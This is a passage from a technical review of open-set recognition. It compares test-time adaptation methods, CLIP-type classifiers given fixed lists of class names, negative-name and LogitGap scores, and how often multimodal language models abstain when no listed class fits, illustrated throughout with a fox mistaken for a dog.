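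Raising entropy accounts for only part of the large improvement in detection. When Gao and colleagues lowered entropy on likely known inputs and left the rest alone, Tent's AUROC rose from 65.0% to 86.1%. Raising entropy on the rest added another 3.2 points. The term that encourages varied predictions may account for part of the first gain, even though it does not distinguish known from unknown inputs. Increasing its weight from 0.1 to 1 raised UniEnt's AUROC from 87.0% to 94.5% but lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.6%.

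UniEnt has other drawbacks. With a transformer on corrupted ImageNet, it raised Tent's AUROC from 59.5% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 58.8%. It also needs large batches. With eight inputs per batch, its combined score on CIFAR-100-C was 31.5, below the 39.9 of a model that did not adapt. And because the mixture always has two curves, UniEnt may sort the odder pets as unknown even when a batch contains no foxes.

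### Using entropy to sort the inputs

Several methods sort inputs by entropy. EATA, an extension of Tent, skips inputs whose entropy is above a fixed limit. It did well after one pass on CIFAR-100-C with house numbers added, reaching 60.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 88.6%, but after 50 passes Lee and colleagues measured an error of 98.8%. As with FixMatch's threshold, early mistakes tend to reinforce themselves.

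Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-Aware Optimization*, use entropy to decide both the direction and the strength of the update. Their method, AEO, is for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It divides the entropy by log K, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and gives each input the weight

w = tanh(b × (entropy − a))

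where a is a threshold and b sets how sharply the weight changes around it. The loss is −w × entropy, so training raises the entropy of inputs above the threshold and lowers that of inputs below it. Inputs near the threshold have little influence. With a = 0.5 and b = 4, two foxes and a dark photograph of a dog would get these weights:

| Input | Probabilities (dog, cat) | Scaled entropy | w | Training makes the model |
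|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fox | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.69 | more confident |
| Second fox | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.12 | slightly less confident |
| Dark dog | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.91 | less confident |

The method gets the first fox and the dog wrong, and has little effect on the second fox. Like any entropy-based filter, it can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones, and here it also trains the model to be more confident in its mistakes.

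AEO also uses its separate predictions for video and sound, pushing them apart for inputs that are likely unknown and together for inputs that are likely known. But it uses the same weight w to decide which inputs are likely unknown, so this second signal cannot correct errors in w.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, reran AEO on a model that recognises seven actions, such as sleeping and swimming, in videos of people. They adapted the model to videos of animals or cartoon characters, with kitchen activities as the unknown classes. The figures are again percentages.

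| Method | Animals: accuracy | Animals: AUROC | Cartoons: accuracy | Cartoons: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.3 | 45.9 | 38.8 | 22.5 |
| Tent | 57.5 | 65.6 | 41.6 | 47.3 |
| Confidence filter | 55.6 | 72.1 | 44.5 | 58.4 |
| UniEnt | 60.2 | 64.0 | 41.0 | 31.9 |
| AEO | 59.9 | 75.1 | 44.2 | 60.3 |

AEO had the best AUROC in both columns. On the cartoon test, the model's initial confidence was misleading. Before adaptation, an unknown activity looked more familiar than a known one in over three-quarters of random pairs. AEO improved on this even though its sorting would have been largely backwards at first. Tent, which does no sorting, gained 25 points, so something other than sorting must account for much of the improvement. Tent's gain also conflicts with the idea that lowering entropy on unknown inputs always harms detection.

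Dong and colleagues object that the confidence filter assumes confidence falls on unknown inputs, which may not be true of such models, and that UniEnt depends on good features. Both objections have some force, but AEO also makes an assumption, because its threshold works only if unknown inputs already tend to have higher entropy than known ones.

### Limiting how confident the model becomes

COME (conservatively minimising entropy) doesn't sort the inputs. It adds an option for "I do not know" to each prediction and then lowers the entropy of the enlarged list. Let S be the sum of the exponentials of the K logits. Each class gets a belief, and the rest goes to uncertainty:

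belief in class k = (exp(z_k) − 1) / S

uncertainty u = K / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty u add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give beliefs of 0.58, 0.15 and 0, and an uncertainty of 0.27. Doubling the logits reduces the uncertainty to 0.05. The energy score is log S, so u is the energy score in another form, and it indicates novelty only where that score does. The formula also requires logits of at least zero, because a negative logit gives a negative belief, whose logarithm is undefined.

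A confident model could lower this new entropy by making its logits larger. Zhang and colleagues therefore want to keep u close to its value in the original model, and they approximate this by treating the length of the logit vector as a constant when they compute the gradient. The gradient then no longer pushes the vector to grow, but it can still change the vector's direction. For example, a fox with logits of 3 and 1 has a logit vector of length 3.16, and turning that vector to (3.16, 0) raises the probability of "dog" from 0.88 to 0.96.

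They also prove an upper limit on confidence. If u stays within δ of its original value u_0, the top probability is at most

1 / [1 + (K − 1) exp(−K / (u_0 − δ))]

The limit is lower for inputs about which the original model was uncertain, as intended. But if u_0 is a share of the total, it cannot exceed 1, so the limit is never below 0.91 with three classes or 0.9996 with ten. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the limit rules out practically nothing, so the support for COME comes from its experiments.

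On corrupted ImageNet without unknown classes, COME raised Tent's average accuracy from 52.8% to 61.2%. The constraint on length alone gave 60.9%, while the new entropy without the constraint gave 52.7%. The "I do not know" option added little to the average, but it helped on the worst type of corruption, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 51.7%.

In another test, half the inputs came from unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues measured how well confidence separated correctly classified images from both misclassified known images and unknown ones. With the hard ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark as the unknown inputs, the false positive rate was 72.5% without adaptation, 77.4% with Tent and 70.7% with Tent and COME. On NINCO, the corresponding rates were 69.9%, 71.9% and 64.3%. Adding COME to Tent therefore brought the rate somewhat below that of the original model in both cases.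 COME gives less protection if the original model already took a fox for a dog with large logits, because the constraint then preserves that low uncertainty.

### Accuracy against detection

Zhao and colleagues argue that methods like UniEnt and AEO have a built-in conflict, because when the detector makes mistakes, the loss lowers the entropy of some unknown inputs and raises the entropy of some known ones. They measured how common this is by choosing the best possible entropy threshold using the true labels, which no deployed model has. Even this threshold sorted only 76.0% of inputs correctly on CIFAR-10-C and 70.2% on CIFAR-100-C, so the loss would change entropy in the wrong direction for about three in ten CIFAR-100-C inputs. Using energy instead of entropy worked about equally well.

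They also explain how lowering entropy damages detection. The final layer's weights are fixed during adaptation, so the model can raise its top logit either by aligning the feature vector more closely with a class's weights or by making it longer. They found that the feature vectors of all inputs grew longer, which blurs the difference in length that Pearce and colleagues had found between those of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

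Their method, ROSETTA, keeps the step that lowers entropy for likely known inputs and adds two losses. One turns the features of those inputs towards a running average for their predicted class, without rewarding longer features. The other shortens the features of likely unknown inputs and replaces the step that raises their entropy. The table shows the effect of adding each part to Tent on CIFAR-100-C.

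| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 54.7 | 65.0 |
| Lower entropy on likely known inputs, with varied predictions | 59.3 | 86.1 |
| With the loss on direction | 60.9 | 86.0 |
| With the loss on length as well | 59.2 | 91.8 |

The loss on feature length raised AUROC by almost 6 points but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, so the trade-off remains. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that ROSETTA slightly outperformed both versions of UniEnt on each measure when all three were added to Tent. When they were added to the confidence filter, ROSETTA had better accuracy than UniEnt+ (60.1% against 58.9%) but a lower AUROC (93.1% against 95.4%). Shortening features has the same weakness as raising entropy, because if the detector mistakes a dark photograph of a dog for an unknown input, that photograph's features will be shortened too.

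### Prototypes and more similar unknown classes

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, try to improve the sorting of known from unknown inputs by combining two signals. One is the angle between an input's features and the class weights in a frozen copy of the original model, as in UniEnt. The other is an uncertainty score similar to COME's, computed from the model's current logits. Their method, UAPA, treats an input as unknown if a weighted sum of the two exceeds a threshold.

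UAPA then stores the features of likely known inputs by predicted class. After every ten batches that contain such inputs, it moves each class's prototype, the typical direction of that class's features, towards the new average. Besides the usual lowering of entropy on likely known inputs and raising of it on likely unknown ones, training pulls the features of likely known inputs towards the prototype of their predicted class and pushes those of likely unknown inputs away from the nearest prototype. The prototypes can track a gradual change, such as worsening snow, but repeated mistakes can also shift them. If the model regularly accepts foxes as dogs, the "dog" prototype moves towards the features of foxes, and training then pulls the features of real dogs the same way.

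On CIFAR-100-C, with house numbers as the unknown inputs, UAPA reached 60.1% accuracy and 93.3% AUROC, compared with 59.0% and 88.1% for UniEnt. Removing UAPA's uncertainty score lowered its accuracy to 57.0% but raised its AUROC to 94.3%.

How these methods compare depends a good deal on who tests them. On CIFAR-10-C, ROSETTA had an AUROC of 93.8% in tests by Zhao and colleagues and 85.1% in tests by Hu and colleagues, who used batches half as large. EATA had an AUROC of 84.3% in tests by Gao and colleagues and 55.4% in tests by Hu and colleagues. These gaps are larger than most of the claimed improvements over other methods.

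House numbers are also easy to tell from animals and vehicles. Hu and colleagues ran a harder test in which they split the CIFAR classes themselves, with four-fifths known and one-fifth unknown:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.8 | 46.8 | 94.0 |
| New μ and σ only | 72.7 | 62.1 | 91.3 |
| Tent | 73.7 | 61.2 | 94.8 |
| Confidence filter | 73.8 | 59.4 | 86.9 |
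| UniEnt | 73.7 | 62.2 | 86.7 |
| COME | 72.6 | 62.9 | 90.9 |
| ROSETTA | 71.8 | 61.4 | 93.0 |
| UAPA | 74.5 | 64.3 | 88.0 |

Recomputing the normalisation statistics raised AUROC by 15 points, and the best of the other methods added only 2.2 more. UniEnt beat Tent by only one point of AUROC, compared with 24 points in Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100-C with house numbers as the unknown images. UniEnt had the lowest FPR95 in this test but would still have accepted nearly seven in eight of the unknown images.

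## Image-and-text models as teachers with a fixed list of names

In the tests of adaptation, a class was unknown because the model had no output for it. CLIP and similar vision-language models have no fixed outputs, because users supply the class names as text and can change them without training. This makes it easy to use such a model as a teacher, but it can still assign only the names on its list.

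### Classifying by comparison with names

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. They trained together on captioned images from the internet, learning to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. CLIP classifies a photograph in three steps:

1. Put each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" and compute the sentence's embedding.
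2. Compute the photograph's embedding.
3. Measure the cosine of the angle between the photograph's embedding and each sentence's, and choose the name with the highest cosine.

Dividing the cosines by a small temperature gives logits, and softmax turns these into probabilities. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a cosine of 0.24 with "dog" and 0.21 with "cat". At a temperature of 0.01, the logits are 24 and 21, so "dog" gets a probability of 0.95. If the user adds "fox", with a cosine of 0.30, it gets a probability of 0.997. The other two cosines do not change, so "dog" remains about 20 times as likely as "cat". The relation that Vongkulbhisal and colleagues used to merge teachers therefore holds exactly for one CLIP model with different lists of names.

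### Never trained on, or not on the list

CLIP's training data very probably included captioned photographs of foxes, so "fox" is a known class for CLIP. It is also an unlisted class if the list of names contains only "cat" and "dog". *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* proposes defining the open-set problem for image-and-text models by the list of names instead of the training data.

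A student that copies only the labels will learn that foxes are dogs or cats, whether the teacher's list lacks the name "fox" or the teacher never trained on foxes. A missing name is easier to correct, since adding "fox" and relabelling the transfer set may be enough. Even without the name, CLIP's image embeddings may still distinguish foxes from dogs, so a student trained to match the embeddings could learn the distinction. If the teacher never trained on foxes, adding the name may not help, because the text network was never trained to place "fox" near pictures of foxes. The training data are usually too large to search by hand, but testing the teacher on a few labelled photographs of foxes would show whether the added name works.

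Tests that remove names from the list measure only the easier of these cases, so they may overstate how well a model handles classes that are also absent from its training data. CLIP's large lead over the other frozen networks in Bhatti and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation.

### Removing the right name

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* tested six classifiers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each classifier labelled every image twice, first with all 1,000 class names available and then with the correct name removed, so every answer in the second round was wrong. The researchers then measured how well three scores separated the correct first-round answers from the second-round errors. The highest cosine is equivalent to the maximum logit. SigLIP does not use softmax, so it has only one score. The figures are percentages.

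| Classifier | Accuracy with all names | AUROC: highest cosine | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| CoCa | 63.4 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| ALIGN | 65.2 | 72.4 | 81.0 | 80.9 |
| SigLIP | 75.7 | 81.0 | – | – |
| ImageBind | 76.8 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 85.4 |

The models make many confident errors despite these AUROCs. Judging by the published counts, an MSP threshold that keeps 95% of CLIP's correct answers also accepts about 69% of its errors. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct keeps only 3.4% of CLIP's correct answers. Even LanguageBind with entropy keeps only 11.1% of its correct answers under the same requirement. These last two figures depend on the mixture, which contained more errors than correct answers, and would be higher if unlisted classes were rare.

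The highest cosine did worse than MSP for every classifier with both scores, whereas Vaze and colleagues had found that the maximum logit did better than MSP for ordinary classifiers. One likely reason is that a cosine ignores the length of the feature vector, and unfamiliar images often have shorter vectors. The same images also appeared in both rounds, so an image that matched most captions poorly had a low cosine even when the classifier's answer was correct.

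CLIP misclassified 38% of the images with the full list of names, and removing the correct name does not change its answer for any of them. These images appear only among the errors, so the AUROC partly measures how well a score detects ordinary mistakes rather than missing names.

The researchers also tested seven object detectors on 4,952 photographs from COCO, a collection with 80 labelled classes. For each photograph, they removed the names of all the labelled objects from the list given to the detectors. Each detector still produced between about 113,000 and 1.5 million detections in total. These totals include very low-confidence detections, which a user would normally discard. But at a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, at most about one in five accepted detections was correct.

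### Adding names that should match nothing

A user can add negative names to the list and reject an image whenever the model chooses one of them. The same study tried random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", as negative names. It also tried skipping the text network and drawing random embeddings from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the real names' embeddings. The table shows the percentage accuracy with all the real names present, and the percentage of the 50,000 errors that remained when the correct name was missing.

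| Classifier | Accuracy: no negatives | Accuracy: 2,500 random words | Errors left | Accuracy: 2,500 random embeddings | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 58.6 | 81.0 |
| CoCa | 63.4 | 58.2 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 99.7 |
| ALIGN | 65.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 62.9 | 82.4 |
| SigLIP | 75.7 | 69.0 | 52.2 | 21.1 | 4.5 |
| ImageBind | 76.8 | 68.4 | 45.7 | 71.9 | 66.7 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5 | 69.1 | 42.5 | 78.4 | 98.1 |

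Random words worked moderately well for every classifier. If an image of a fox has a cosine of 0.24 with "dog", one of the 2,500 strings on the list may well reach 0.25 and be chosen instead. The same string can also score higher than the correct name on an odd-looking dog, which is why accuracy falls. Random embeddings hardly affected CoCa and LanguageBind, but made SigLIP reject most of the images it should have classified.

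Losing some correct labels may be acceptable for a teacher with plenty of unlabelled images. With 2,500 random words, ImageBind lost 11% of its correct labels and 54% of its false ones. However, the remaining errors can be the more troublesome ones. For some classifiers, the negatives mostly caught errors with high uncertainty, which a threshold would have removed anyway. CLIP lost 30% of its errors, but at the threshold that kept 95% of its correct answers, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose only from 46.2% to 49.8%.

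The detectors varied even more. A hundred random embeddings cut OV-DETR's false detections by three-quarters and hardly changed its average precision on listed objects. The same number removed all of Detic's false detections but lowered its average precision from 39.1% to 0.7%. The researchers found no design feature that explained the difference, so anyone using this method needs to test it on their own model.

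The researchers added real names to the ImageNet list, choosing related classes that were not too similar to the existing ones. Both accuracy and the detection of unlisted classes got worse as the list grew, although in theory a list of every possible class would solve the problem. Each new name is another possible wrong answer for images of the existing classes. It therefore makes sense for a user who expects foxes to add "fox", but adding a whole dictionary is likely to make results worse.

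Later methods ask a language model to suggest the negative names. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives a picture and its supposed class to a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, and asks for visually similar categories from "broader and different domains". If the supposed class is "husky", this request could exclude wolves and foxes, the animals most likely to be mistaken for one. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) objects that negative names make a detector sensitive to prompt wording and add settings that may not carry over to other data.

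*PWLR* (2026) has a multimodal model describe in advance what distinguishes each listed class from the classes most similar to it, then checks a new image against those descriptions, so it doesn't have to guess the unknown classes. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, similarly check whether an image provides enough evidence for its predicted class. They report that a stronger image network can make confident mistakes on look-alike classes more often, so a better CLIP-type teacher is not necessarily safer with foxes.

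### The gap between the largest logit and the others

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a score that needs no extra names. They noticed that an image of a listed class tends to have one high logit and many low ones, while the logits of an unlisted class are flatter. Their score, LogitGap, sorts the logits from largest to smallest and averages the distance from the first to the next ones:

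LogitGap = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j=2}^{N} (z_1 − z_j)

Here z_1 is the largest logit and N is the number of logits used. A larger gap means that the image looks more familiar.

Suppose a list contains five kinds of animal, including huskies and malamutes, which look very similar:

| Image | Sorted logits | MSP | LogitGap, N = 5 | LogitGap, N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 25, 24, 14, 13, 12 | 0.73 | 9.25 | 6 |
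| Fox | 25, 24, 20, 19, 18 | 0.73 | 4.75 | 3 |

Both images have the same MSP and the same maximum logit, to two decimal places. LogitGap separates them because the husky resembles only two of the named classes, while the fox somewhat resembles all five. This helps when an ambiguous image of a listed class would otherwise look like a new class. But a fox that strongly resembled dogs and nothing else on the list would also have a large gap.

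When there are many classes, the lowest logits belong to names unrelated to the image and mainly add noise. Liang and colleagues therefore set N to 20% of the number of classes. Alternatively, they choose N using at most 100 images of listed classes, plus artificial unknowns made by blending those images' features and adding noise.

They tested the score on a version of CLIP with either all 1,000 ImageNet names or 100 of them. The table gives averages, in per cent, over three collections of unlisted classes, with N set to 20%.

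| Score | 1,000 names: AUROC | 1,000 names: FPR95 | 100 names: AUROC | 100 names: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 74.8 | 81.6 | 89.1 | 52.5 |
| Maximum logit | 77.0 | 77.5 | 90.1 | 46.7 |
| MSP | 77.2 | 78.8 | 90.4 | 49.9 |
| LogitGap | 79.2 | 75.2 | 91.4 | 44.2 |

LogitGap was better than the other scores in both tests, but with 1,000 names it still accepted three-quarters of the unlisted images. Using the artificial unknowns to choose N improved the FPR95 by only 0.3 points. Shortening the list made a much larger difference than changing the score, probably in part because a list of 100 names contains fewer classes that look like any given unlisted class.

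Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap has a false positive rate no higher than MSP's if the softmax temperature T exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for ImageNet. The practical value of this result is limited. At so high a temperature, softmax is almost linear, and

MSP ≈ (1/K) [1 + (z_1 − z̄)/T]

where z̄ is the mean logit. MSP then ranks images almost exactly as LogitGap does when it uses all K logits. The theorem therefore implies little about MSP at ordinary temperatures, and the case for LogitGap depends on the experiments.

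### When confidence ranked the classes backwards

Multimodal language models can also classify with a list of names, which the user writes into the prompt as lettered options. *RSAJEV* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies such a classifier for aerial photographs, using a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with extra training. The prompt ends with a special answer token, and the model compares its internal representation at that token with the weights for "A", "B" and so on. A softmax over the letters gives the probabilities.

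The test used UCM, a collection of aerial photographs in 21 classes, with 14 treated as seen and seven as unseen. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the letters had an AUROC of 0.385, so in more than 60% of random pairs of one seen-class and one unseen-class photograph, the model was more confident about the unseen-class one. Retraining the model on the 14 seen classes alone raised the AUROC to 0.764.

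The word "seen" is misleading for the first result. The model's weights came from training on another collection, AID, where the letters never stood for the UCM classes, and the model classified only 27.4% of the "seen" images correctly. The result therefore does not show that the model was more confident about new classes than about those it had learned.

Chen and colleagues call the reversal an artefact of using weights trained on other class names. They also note that the letters include no option for "none of the above". The missing option cannot explain the reversal, because the retrained model lacked it too. Weights from another collection do not always cause a reversal, as the tests on AID (20 seen and 10 unseen classes) show. The last two columns of the table show the AUROCs of distance scores computed from the same internal representation.

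| Test classes | Letter training | Letters (MSP) | Cosine to class average | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | AID | 0.385 | 0.883 | 0.915 |
| UCM | 14 seen UCM classes | 0.764 | 0.912 | 0.943 |
| AID | UCM | 0.732 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| AID | 20 seen AID classes | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.994 |

The weights trained on UCM could match letters to unfamiliar names, and classified AID images from the full list of 30 classes with 96.4% accuracy. The weights trained on AID mostly could not do the same on UCM. So the reversal occurred where the model failed to use the list, not in every case where it had trained on other names.

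That failure explains why confidence was uninformative, but it does not fully explain the AUROC, which would be near 0.5 for an uninformative score. The two collections share several scene types, so some of the seven "unseen" classes may have been more familiar from AID than the 14 "seen" ones. Chen and colleagues warn about such overlap in other benchmarks but did not test whether it explains their own result.

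The distance scores worked well even when the letter score did not, so the internal representation still separated the two groups. But the distance scores used 16 labelled reference images for each seen class, which the letter score did not. The retrained model's "unseen" classes were new only to its extra training, since the original Qwen model had learned from a large collection of images and text. Low accuracy on a few labelled images of listed classes is a good reason not to trust such a model's confidence when using it as a teacher.

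### Labellers that could answer "none of these"

A multimodal language model writes its answer as text, so unlike CLIP it can give a name that isn't on the list. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave four models all 1,000 ImageNet names and told them to choose one. Annotators had checked 31,250 of the images and found that 1,345 showed nothing on the list. The table shows the percentage of the models' answers that were not on the list.

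| Model | All images | Images with no listed class |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5 | 24.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8 | 42.5 |

When no listed name applied, the models answered from outside the list more often, but most of the time they still chose a listed name. An answer from outside the list is also a poor sign of a new class. Only about 13% of GPT-4o's off-list answers were for images with no listed class. Such an answer can be just a more specific name, as when Qwen3-VL called a suspension bridge "Brooklyn bridge".

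Kisel and colleagues replace each answer that is not on the list with the listed name whose text embedding is closest. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 52.8% to 62.8% and GPT-4o's from 81.3% to 82.4%. When the model is used as a teacher, the same step could change a correct answer of "fox" to "dog" if "fox" is not on the list. The accuracy figures do not reflect this harm, because any answer counts as correct when no listed class applies.

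An explicit option to abstain does not solve the problem either. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) asked models to identify bird species and dog breeds from four options. They then replaced the correct option with "None of the above". When the options were descriptions without class names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "None of the above" for 3.2% of the birds and 3.8% of the dogs. InternVL2.5-8B did so for 17.7% and 33.5%. Random guessing would give 25%. Including the class names raised Qwen's figures to 20.0% and 11.3%. Both models were almost always right when the wrong options had nothing to do with dogs.

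Atabuzzaman and colleagues also tested the models with the correct option kept and "None of the above" added as a fifth. InternVL's accuracy on birds fell from 61.4% to 55.7%, so it sometimes abstained when it should have answered. When the photographs were blurred, InternVL abstained on 85% to 97% of them, while Qwen abstained on only 5% to 10%. InternVL was therefore much more likely to abstain because of a poor image than because of a missing class. As a filter, it would discard many blurred dogs and keep most clear photographs of foxes. Both models are small and have been replaced by newer ones, so these rates may not apply to the best current labellers.

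Larger models have a similar weakness, however. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading vision-language models on 2,079 questions, including some that the researchers made unanswerable. With ordinary prompts the models rarely abstained, and even simple confidence thresholds did better. The models did abstain when the image or text evidence was entirely missing, but they tried to interpret degraded or contradictory evidence. A picture of a fox, when the only names on the list are "cat" and "dog", is closer to the second case, because it contains plenty of evidence and much of it fits "dog".

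The prompt's wording also affects what these rates mean. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that offering an "unanswerable" option tests whether a model can judge answerability when prompted, not whether it would abstain unprompted. A labelling prompt that lists only class names relies on the model to abstain unprompted. A high abstention rate can also come from a model that abstains too readily. The MM-UPD benchmark, as *Dr. No* (2026) describes it, therefore pairs each question with a version that lacks the correct option. A model gets credit only if it answers the first and abstains on the second, so a model that always chooses "none" scores zero.

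A user can also ask a multimodal labeller about each class separately. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) uses labels of this kind, marking every category on a list as relevant or irrelevant to the image. An image of a fox could then get no label, as with OpenMatch's separate detectors for each class, but only if the model answers "no" to "dog".
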